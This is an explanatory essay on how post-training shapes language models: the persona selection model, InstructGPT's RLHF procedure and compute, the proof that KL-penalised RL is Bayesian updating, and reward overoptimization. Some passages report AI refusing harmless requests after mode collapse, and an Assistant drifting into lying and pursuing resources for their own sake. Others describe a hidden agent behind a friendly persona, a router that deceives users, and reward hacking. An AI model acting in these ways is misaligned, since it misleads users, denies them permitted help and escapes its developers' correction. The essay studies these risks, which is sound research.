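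Each training example serves as evidence about the Assistant, so if training favours a certain reply, the network shifts towards the sort of character who would give it. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, training a model to use archaic bird names also led it to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. In another, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so. The same reasoning could explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general.

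Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that developers had no evident reason to train. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI. This suggests that the network draws on such writing when it has to invent a motive for an AI. It isn't evidence that the model had a secret goal, because the researchers supplied that idea.

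A third line of evidence comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how much each model is behaving like an assistant. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant end of this direction made it respond as if it did not know it was an AI. This is the most direct support for the claim that post-training builds on characters already in the network. Marks and colleagues warn, though, that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to recognize than new ones.

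A commenter complained that most of this evidence came before the theory, and that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code, for example, are careless and mean no harm. One of the three researchers replied that the training examples looked deliberately harmful, and that nobody would have predicted a modern persona from archaic bird names. The commenter granted that the bird-name result was harder to explain away. The complaint still applies to the behavioural evidence, because almost anything a chatbot does will resemble some character in some book, so successful predictions of surprising results would be stronger evidence.

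### Whether anything lies behind the persona

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, questions whether the theory is complete, because post-training might also give the network goals and agency that do not belong to any character.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has alien goals of its own and could drop the mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine, and only the characters it runs have agency.

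A simple mechanism called the router chooses which persona the network uses. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, so the system deceives its user even though examining either character would reveal no dishonesty.

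The evidence counts against both extremes. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a computer file and completed the file instead of writing a poem. A hidden agent with steady aims of its own would presumably show itself more often in such settings.

A second experiment is harder to explain as pure prediction. The researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks for the model. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message at "it came up" and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" with a probability of 88% and "tails" with 1%. Across 50 variations, the model consistently favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while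 its base model typically stayed near 50% for each.

The sentence was the user's, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own lines. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does refute the idea that a post-trained model only predicts how a coin would land.

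There are still reasons to expect personas to account for most of the agency. Learning tends to reuse existing abilities, and a network that can already simulate goal-directed people can use that ability to meet the demands of post-training. But AlphaZero learned to pursue wins with no human games to imitate, so reinforcement learning can create agency without a persona. If heavy reinforcement learning did this to a language model, something like the old reward maximizer could develop behind a friendly character.

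### What heavier post-training might do

Anthropic is also unsure whether the theory will remain accurate as post-training grows. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Anthropic expected it to keep growing. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory worked no worse at the end of that year, but they offered no measurement.

Much depends on how much post-training teaches new abilities rather than drawing out old ones. Studies disagree on this. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn ciphers that are uncommon in pretraining text, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities from scratch. *preface to simulacra and simulators*, an introduction to janus's early work, argues for continuity on the grounds that a chatbot's knowledge still comes mostly from prediction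 and that reinforcement learning needs an assistant character to start from. This is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to start from the Assistant, but a weaker reason to expect that character to last.

Marks and colleagues thought personas might matter less if developers trained models for work unlike anything people do, such as directly running hundreds of scattered factories. But they also thought personas might matter more over time, because each generation of chatbots leaves text about itself on the web, and later models learn from that text what an AI assistant is like.

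Another commenter on their post expected heavier training to distort the Assistant without replacing it. In this commenter's account, training first gives the model a stable identity as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. During long training on difficult tasks, the model then comes to count a convenient turn of phrase as honest, and later a lie that gets the task done. The model begins by gathering information and resources because they help it serve its users. After enough training, it may pursue them for their own sake, because checking each time whether they serve the user takes effort and sometimes gets in the way.

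In this scenario, training distorts the Assistant itself, rather than selecting an existing malicious persona or producing an alien agent that hides behind the Assistant. One of the three researchers asked whether the result would be descended from the Assistant but unlike any persona in the pretraining text, much as a bat's wing and a whale's flipper descend from the same ancestral limb. Under the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which researchers can learn to detect from the many examples in human writing. A sufficiently distorted Assistant might have motives for which human writing offers no examples, and the model would then lose this advantage.

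## InstructGPT: how light the adjustment by reward was

How far post-training can distort a character depends partly on how much of it there is, and in the early 2020s there was little. In 2022, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. It helped make reinforcement learning from human feedback the standard way to turn a base model into an assistant, and ChatGPT followed later that year. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. Even a light adjustment can change what a system aims at, so we can't conclude from this figure alone that InstructGPT was still essentially a predictor.

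### From melodies to summaries

The method began with *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), which trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. The network's melodies were dull, and 63% of their notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. The researchers then wrote a reward based on textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key. They knew the rules were an incomplete guide to good music, so they also penalized the network for diverging from its original version. Excessive repetition fell to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the original network assigned its notes about as little probability as random ones.

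Jaques and colleagues wrote that the network learned most of its information from data and that the reward corrected certain properties of its output. The penalty did not prevent every failure. In a second experiment, on designing drug-like molecules, the network exploited the reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N", and the researchers had to add a rule against very short answers.

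Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the handwritten rules with human judgment, an approach that researchers had already tried on simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people an excerpt from a book with four continuations by GPT-2 and asked them to choose the happiest or the most vividly descriptive. About 5,000 choices for each style were enough to tune a model whose continuations judges preferred to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. In a related test without a KL penalty, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

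Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People 61% of the time preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the posters' own. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

### The procedure

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked of GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers, without any reward.

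The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them written by models that had learned from the demonstrations. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these comparisons. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, *r*. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

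P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

The loss is again a negative logarithm, this time of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the model predicts a 0.73 probability that the person prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so even an excellent reward model would often be wrong about an individual choice.

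In the last stage, the training program drew a customer's prompt, the language model wrote an answer, the reward model, not a person, scored it, and the episode ended. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable, while limiting how much any one update could change the language model.

PPO limits the size of each step, but many small steps can still add up to a large change in the model. The KL penalty discourages this. For each token, the program divides the probability the current model gave it by the probability the starting model would have given it, and subtracts β times the logarithm of that ratio from the reward. If tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the logarithm is ln 3, or about 1.10. With β at 0.02, the penalty for that token is about 0.022.

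Adding up the tokens gives the penalty for a whole answer, and averaging over answers gives the KL divergence. For a policy π and a starting model π₀, training therefore tries to maximize:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

For InstructGPT, π₀ was the model already trained on demonstrations, not the base model. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer. They also wrote that it keeps answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, because heavy optimization eventually makes the reward model's scores misleading. The objective has an exact solution, which other researchers later interpreted as a Bayesian update of the starting model.

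Despite the penalty, reward training made InstructGPT worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising β to a hundred times its usual value did not fully restore its performance. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reward stage worked better, though some losses remained.

### Measuring "light"

GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, each equal to a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. For the largest InstructGPT model, learning from demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reward stage took 60, together about 1.8% of the pretraining figure. Mixing in pretraining text roughly doubled the length of the reward stage, so the part that used reward probably took less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Reinforcement learning has taken a larger share of training since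 2024.

The reward stage also used little data:

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tuned model | 774 million weights | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Human judgments | 5,000 per style; up to 60,000 for summaries | 64,832 comparisons | rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| Answers written during reinforcement learning | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
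| β | 0.03 and 0.1 for summaries; variable for style | 0.05 | 0.02 |

InstructGPT wrote 256,000 practice answers to about 31,000 different prompts. Each answer was at most 1,000 tokens long, so together they contained less than a thousandth as many tokens as GPT-3's pretraining text. The reward model gave each answer only one score.

A small β means a weak penalty for diverging from the starting model, so the small values of β are not evidence of a light adjustment. At a β of 0.02, a divergence of ten nats lowers the reward by only 0.2 points. A difference of 0.2 points between two answers corresponds to a predicted 55% chance that people prefer the better one. InstructGPT's training would thus allow ten nats of divergence for a slight improvement. Ouyang and colleagues found that values of β around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and that both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

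The most direct measure of how far training moved a model is its divergence from the starting model. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold this divergence at 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for happy text. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.42 per token. This means the tuned model typically gave each token it wrote about one and a half times the probability that the starting model would have given it. Over the whole continuation, this compounds to a factor of about 22,000, so the tuned model's typical output was possible but very unlikely under the starting model.

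The method allows much larger divergences than this. Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, and one of their models reached a divergence of 250 nats on summaries of at most about 48 tokens, or more than five nats per token. By that point, people liked its summaries less.

### What reward added

In InstructGPT's best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the small model because it did what people asked, but tuning had not made it as capable as the large one. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description, the small model scored 54.9% before tuning and 55.2% afterwards, while the large GPT-3 scored 78.1%.

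GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions even when it had the ability. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote a list of further story assignments, which would be a reasonable continuation of a page of writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options, though it answered the question in about half of its other attempts. The researchers picked both prompts to illustrate the difference, but the code example shows that tuning could improve an answer without teaching the model anything new about code.

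Prompting could also produce some of the improvement that came from tuning, without changing the model's weights. The contractors preferred the large InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt began with a few examples of instructions and good answers.

In the 2019 summarization experiments, training by reward strengthened GPT-2's existing habit of copying from articles, because copying earned high ratings. Ziegler and colleagues found that before tuning, GPT-2 began 10% of its summaries of news articles by copying the article's first three words. After tuning, it did so 78% of the time, and nearly all of its sentences came straight from the articles. The researchers had told the judges to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They also suspected that some judges checked for copying as a quick way to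 check accuracy.

Reward may not be necessary for this kind of change. In *LIMA* (2023), researchers tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. The model learned to follow instructions well, including complex requests such as planning a trip. The researchers wanted to compare the importance of pretraining and later tuning, and their result suggests that pretraining had supplied most of what an assistant needs.

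These results strongly suggest that the models of this period got most of their abilities from pretraining, and that reward mainly changed which of those abilities they used and when. Like GPT-3, the results are evidence against the conjecture that general ability would come from learning to maximize reward.

### From little training to no new goal

The adjustment could have given the model a new goal even though it used only 2% of the compute, because a system's goals can take far less training than its abilities. For example, a chess program might look ahead and pick the move with the best estimated chance of winning. Almost all the work of building such a program goes into the estimates, but changing a single sign in its code would make it pick the worst move instead and use all of its skill to lose.

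Something similar happened by accident in 2019, when a programming error flipped the sign of the reward while Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write happy text. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model remained fluent while training pushed it towards the text that people rated lowest. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

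The accident shows that the amount of training is a poor guide to its direction. The accident is weaker evidence about goals, because a model can write explicit text out of habit, without planning to achieve anything. But if some of a system's existing behaviours are goal-directed, choosing among them can be enough to change its aims. In the story of Linda and David, altering one sentence could change what David wanted without any training. Similarly, reward that made one character much more likely than another could change the aims users encounter, even if it taught the network no new skills.

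InstructGPT's training also affected its behaviour on tasks that were rare in the training data. About 96% of the data was in English and very little involved code, yet the model often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about programs. This fits the view that the model had these abilities before this training. It also means that a little training on one kind of task can change a model's behaviour on many others, and someone worried about training giving models new goals would point to that.

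The amount of training is better evidence of whether a model acquired a goal if that goal requires mechanisms the base model lacks, as reward maximization may. Learning to predict reward and act on the prediction would be difficult from 256,000 scores, unless pretraining had already supplied most of the mechanisms. InstructGPT's training also gave a reward maximizer little advantage, because each episode consisted of one answer to one prompt, with no opportunity to tamper with the reward model. A model that tried to be helpful would have received nearly as much reward as one that tried to score well.

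Maximizing reward and serving users would call for different behaviour where the contractors' ratings departed from what users needed. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions had led contractors to reward humility, and that the reward model had learned to favour hedging. A model trying to maximize its score would hedge like this, but so would one in which training had only strengthened a habit of hedging.

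## The proof that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is Bayesian updating

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to maximize its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from a starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that a model that fully achieved this would have the probabilities of the starting model after an update by Bayes' rule, with the reward as the evidence. The paper suggested that reinforcement learning is therefore the wrong framework for thinking about how developers tune language models. The mathematics is correct, but how much it supports that conclusion depends on the size of β and on how close real training comes to the optimum.

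### Distribution collapse

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Its expected reward is 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35. Moving probability from A or B to C always raises the expected reward, so without a penalty the best policy is to answer C every time.

Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. If C is even slightly better than the rest, the objective penalizes any probability that remains on A or B. Neither a perfect reward nor a training program that tried every possible text would prevent the collapse.

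Korbak illustrated the problem with an experiment adapted from Khalifa and colleagues. The reward was 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for all other text. Infinitely many texts qualify, and repeating the word does not increase the reward, yet the tuned model wrote "Paris" as often as possible.

A model that tends to repeat "Paris" is less likely to leave it out entirely. If each of 20 words has a 10% chance of being "Paris", the text has an 88% chance of containing it at least once. At 50% per word, it is almost certain to appear. But a model that wrote varied, natural sentences about Paris would also have earned full reward. The objective allowed the collapse without requiring it, because all qualifying texts earned the same reward.

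Collapse can also affect what a text is about. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story from Paul Christiano, a co-author of OpenAI's early RLHF papers, about a model that OpenAI over-trained to write positive text. The model ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt was.

### Deriving the optimum

With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. Write π₀(*x*) for the starting model's probability of a complete text *x*, and *r*(*x*) for its reward. The optimum is:

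π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

Each text's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by *Z*, the sum of these products over all texts, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the two distributions:

*r*(*x*) = β ln *Z* + β ln( π\*(*x*) / π₀(*x*) )

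Now take any policy π. For a text *x*, its reward after the penalty is *r*(*x*) − β ln(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)). Substituting the expression for *r*(*x*) cancels π₀ and leaves β ln *Z* − β ln(π(*x*)/π\*(*x*)). Averaging over the texts that π writes gives:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β ln *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β ln *Z* is the same for every policy, so training can raise the objective only by reducing the policy's divergence from π\*. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty is therefore the same task as imitating π\*. The divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the unique optimum.

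In the three-answer example with β at 1, *Z* is 0.70 + 0.25*e* + 0.05*e*² = 1.749, and the highest achievable score is its logarithm, 0.559. The untuned model scores 0.35. A model that has collapsed to always answering C scores less than the untuned model, because its reward of 2 minus a penalty of ln 20, or about 3.00, leaves −1.00.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability of each possibility before the evidence arrives. It multiplies each of these probabilities by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. The formula for π\* has exactly this form, with the starting model as the prior.

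The evidence in this update is an imaginary report that the text is good. In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues let exp(*r*(*x*)) be the probability of that report given the text, which works if rewards are never above zero, since a probability can't exceed 1. For example, the reward might be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose the model writes a polite reply 60% of the time and a sarcastic one 40% of the time, and their chances of being inoffensive are 0.9 and 0.3. Multiplying each reply's probability by its chance of being inoffensive gives 0.54 for the polite reply and 0.12 for the sarcastic one. Dividing 0.54 by the total, 0.66, gives the polite reply an updated probability of 82%.

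Nobody can compute the posterior directly for real text, because *Z* is a sum over every text the model could write. Statisticians often handle such cases with variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In RLHF, that family is the set of distributions the network can produce as its weights vary, and the penalized reward is the standard measure of fit.

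In RLHF, the exponential also has a natural interpretation, because the reward model's formula makes exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) the odds that a person prefers answer A to answer B. When β is 1, the optimal policy's odds of writing A over B are the starting model's odds multiplied by these preference odds. When β is smaller, the preference odds are raised to the power 1/β before multiplying.

InstructGPT's β of 0.02 therefore raises the preference odds to the 50th power. A one-point reward advantage, which corresponds to preference odds of 2.7 to 1, becomes a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. A commenter on Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues' *Interactions with other approaches* suggested that typical penalties amount to updating on a pretend dataset with 50 copies of each example.

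### Why the size of β matters

The same formula covers both gentle adjustment and near-maximization:

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | Divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.35 | 0 nats |
| 10 | 67% | 27% | 6% | 0.38 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 99.98% | 2.00 | 2.99 |

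The tuned model still resembles the original when β is 1, but it is nearly the collapsed policy when β is 0.1. Every step of the derivation applies at both values, so a Bayesian update can change the model greatly, just as overwhelming evidence makes a Bayesian almost certain.

Real answers are much longer and each is far less probable, so β has to be smaller before one answer dominates. Suppose a typical 100-token answer has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the starting model, and one such answer scores two points more than all the others, which score alike. At a β of 0.02, which InstructGPT used, tuning multiplies that answer's probability relative to the others by e¹⁰⁰, making it as probable as all the others combined. With this setting, the tuned model could come close to collapse if one answer stood out by a few points, but it would keep plenty of variety if thousands of good answers scored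 about the same.

The result also depends on the shape of the reward. In the Paris experiment, every qualifying text earns the same reward, so the formula multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. If the starting model mentions Paris in one text in a thousand, a β of 0.1 raises the share to 96%. As β shrinks towards zero, the share approaches 100%, and the texts remain as varied as the starting model's texts about Paris. With a pass-or-fail reward, even a tiny penalty therefore gives ordinary conditioning on a pass.

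### The same distribution without training

Korbak and colleagues think their view is useful in practice mainly because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of sampling from it. A tuned model might behave badly because the target was wrong or because training approximated it poorly, and these problems need different fixes.

A program could sample from the target without training. It would have the starting model write an answer, then keep or discard it at random, with a higher chance of keeping answers with higher rewards. In the example with β at 1, it would always keep C, keep B 37% of the time and keep A 14% of the time. Overall, it would keep about one answer in four, and the kept answers would follow the tuned optimum exactly.

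The network in this program is the unmodified starting model, so the outputs of a model at the optimum can't show that tuning gave it a new goal. They can't rule out a new goal either, because the theorem doesn't describe how a model decides what to write.

### The double dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues went on to argue that RLHF works because of divergence minimization, not reward maximization. They borrowed the idea of a double dissociation from neuropsychology, where researchers separate two abilities by finding some patients who have lost only the first and others who have lost only the second. They wrote that reinforcement learning alone leads to collapse, while divergence minimization works well without it.

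Their main example of the second case was generative distributional control, from Khalifa and colleagues. This method also defines a target distribution that reflects what people want, but it minimizes KL(π\* ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π\*). Reversing the order means averaging over texts from the target instead of the model, so the method is no longer equivalent to reinforcement learning. Its results were comparable to RLHF's. Ordinary supervised training also minimizes a divergence, between the distribution of its training examples and the model.

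One can still describe RLHF as reinforcement learning by counting the penalty as part of the reward, but this adjusted reward depends on the policy. The more often the model writes a text, the lower that text's reward. In Sutton and Barto's framework, the reward does not depend on the agent's current policy. Korbak and colleagues called the reinforcement learning description a mere redescription that gives no reason for choosing this particular reward.

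The argument shows that preserving a distribution matters, but it is less persuasive as a case against reward, because the target distribution in generative distributional control also encodes a preference. With either method, someone has to specify what the model should write more of. The equivalence also holds in both directions, so the proof can't establish which description is more fundamental.

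The claim that reinforcement learning fails without a KL penalty has also weakened. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* includes a training run without the penalty (β = 0) and describes the resulting curve as healthy.

### Christiano and Hilton on the penalty

When Korbak posted the argument on an online forum in 2022, Christiano broadly agreed with it but thought developers should often want a model that always gives its best answer. He reasoned that if a model has worked out which answer looks best, choosing another at random only makes things worse. Another commenter gave the example of finding the shortest path through a maze, where spreading probability over several longer paths has no benefit.

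Korbak and colleagues partly anticipated this in a footnote. They granted that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one, but noted that a model that keeps a full distribution also gives a measure of its uncertainty. The single most probable output is also often poor, so it can be better to draw several answers and choose the one that most of them support.

Christiano also thought that closeness to web text was a convenience. If users want ten different answers, the developer should reward variety directly, and there is no particular reason to expect web text to have the right amount. He thought the penalty was mainly useful for keeping the model exploring and for slowing its changes so that the reward model could keep up.

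Korbak replied that web text might already reflect human knowledge and values fairly well. The reward would then only have to correct it, and the reward model would only have to be accurate on text similar to what people write. A good Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly. Another commenter doubted that people would ever be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, and so wanted to stay close to existing data.

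Christiano and Korbak differ mainly in how much they trust the reward. Christiano's objection is sound if the reward captures everything the developer wants. Reward models fall well short of that, so Korbak's case for a prior is stronger in practice. But Korbak assumes that staying close to a good predictor keeps behaviour acceptable, which Cohen and colleagues later disputed with a proof about advanced agents.

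Jacob Hilton of OpenAI raised a different objection. Hilton had worked on PPO, and Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman's *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* examines how such algorithms control the size of their updates. Hilton expected any reasonable method of raising reward slowly to work as long as developers were changing models only a little. With suitable settings, they could drop the penalty entirely, because PPO already limits the size of each update.

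Korbak replied that limiting the steps or stopping early acts as an implicit penalty, so the result is still an update of a prior. An idealized version of such training supports this reply. Suppose each step maximizes reward minus 10 times the divergence from the previous step's policy. By the formula for π\*, each step multiplies every probability by exp(*r*/10) and rescales. After ten steps, the factors multiply to exp(*r*), so the policy is the same as under a fixed penalty with β = 1. After 100 steps, the policy is the same as with β = 0.1.

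In this idealized case, early stopping and an explicit penalty produce the same family of policies, and training longer has the same effect as lowering β. Without an explicit penalty, however, nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, so it moves steadily towards collapse if training continues. PPO's steps only roughly follow this pattern. Hubinger and colleagues do not think the formal result holds for implicit penalties such as early stopping, though they cite experiments by Gao and colleagues suggesting that the difference may matter little in practice. In those experiments, an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score for a given divergence but did not improve the true quality of the answers.

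### When the model acts in an environment

Robert Kirk, then a doctoral student at University College London, asked whether the argument would extend to models that query a search engine or talk with a person during training. He pointed out that the model's output is only part of such an interaction, and thought that future systems would probably work this way.

The equivalence can fail. Suppose a model can either answer from memory for a guaranteed reward of 1, or run a search that leads to a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The starting model chooses each option half the time. Both options have an expected reward of 1, so reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves the choice at 50–50 for any β.

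Bayesian updating on the reward gives a different answer because it favours whole histories that ended well, even if by luck. With β at 0.1, the weight for memory is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while the average weight for searching is about 240 million. The posterior therefore puts more than 99.99% of its probability on having searched. A policy that copied this choice would almost always search, even though it cannot control whether searching turns out well.

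The mathematics can handle this if the approximation is allowed to change the model's actions but not the environment's responses. The result is again reinforcement learning, but it no longer matches the full posterior.

Korbak and colleagues placed their result within a framework called control as inference, which assumes that an agent acted well and infers what it probably did. Researchers had already criticized common versions of this framework. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* showed that a popular approximation can perform poorly even on basic problems, because it ignores how an agent's actions affect what it will learn later. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* found that earlier approximations "do not implement genuine statistical inference". These criticisms do not affect the formula for a single answer scored by a known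 reward, because the model has no environment to explore in that case.

Korbak responded to Kirk that the choice of framework depends on what people want from a language model. Someone who wants a decision-maker may value closeness to text only as a means to that end, while someone who wants a knowledgeable question-answerer may value it for its own sake. Kirk replied that the paper had not made this motivation clear, and that diversity, if valuable, should be part of the objective. The exchange leaves the Bayesian view best suited to chatbots that give one answer at a time, which matters more now that developers train language models as agents.

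### Training that stops early

The theorem describes the optimum, and real training stops before reaching it. Hubinger and colleagues consider the result only suggestive of how trained models behave. They give the example of mode collapse, in which a tuned model finds one way to earn high reward and neglects others that are equally good. For instance, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse harmless requests. The optimum would keep equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so these models have departed from it, and they might also differ from it in more worrying ways.

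Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence in Anthropic's experiments. The formula does give this relation if the starting model's rewards follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the gain in reward from 1 to 2 and the divergence from 0.5 nats to 2, so the divergence quadruples when the gain doubles. This is some evidence that real training passes near the theoretical optima, though a similar curve could have other explanations.

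### Bad rewards and the December 2022 debate

A second discussion, in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), considered how the result applies when rewards are flawed. The commenter davidad argued that human raters often reward impressive-looking fabrications over an honest "I don't know". In ordinary text, arguments that look well reasoned are also somewhat more likely to be sound. Davidad expected filtering to preserve this connection and reinforcement learning to break it, because the model would learn to produce arguments that look well reasoned but aren't.

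Shlegeris replied that, according to the formula, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty only reweights the starting model's answers by their rewards at the optimum. It therefore shouldn't generally break the connection more than picking the best of several answers would.

Sam Marks described a toy model in which reinforcement learning and filtering give different results. One part of the model produces text that is true and persuasive, another text that is only true, and a third text that is only persuasive. The reward measures persuasiveness, and training can change only how much each part contributes. If the third part is the most persuasive, the trained model uses only that part and truthfulness disappears. Filtering the original mixture for persuasive answers would have selected for truth as well. Christiano pointed out that this toy model cannot represent the Bayesian posterior. Marks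 agreed, and suspected that real networks might also have trouble representing it.

Even a network that represented the posterior perfectly could produce bad outputs if the reward contained a large error. The commenter LawrenceC imagined a million normal sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one nonsensical sentence that exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 100,000. Keeping only the sentences with rewards above 99 leaves about 10,000, so the nonsensical one appears about once in 10,000 draws.

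A KL penalty does much worse. If all the sentences start out equally likely, a β of 5,000 gives the bad one a probability of 99.8%. Raising β to 10,000 cuts this to about 2%, but the best normal sentence is then only 1% more likely than the worst, so the model has learned almost nothing about which sentences are good. Capping the reward at 100 would fix this example. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards because a bound limits how far the update can move the model from its starting point.

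## Three results on what the KL penalty cannot do

Work published between 2022 and 2025 found three problems with relying on a KL penalty for safety. Korbak and colleagues had proved that, at the optimum, reinforcement learning with this penalty only reweights what the base model would write, which suggests that a developer could keep the tuned model behaving much as before by keeping the divergence small. The first problem is that the penalty may do no more than stop training early. The second is that it can fail to restrain a policy that exploits rare but enormous errors in the reward. The third is that it keeps the policy close to an imitation of people, which may allow things that the people would never do.

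### How quality rises and then falls

Asking people to rate answers throughout a training run is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated the scores from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion weights, as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict the labels. They then tuned a policy to score well on a proxy and tracked its gold score.

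The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting model, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed a simple curve:

gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* ln *d*)

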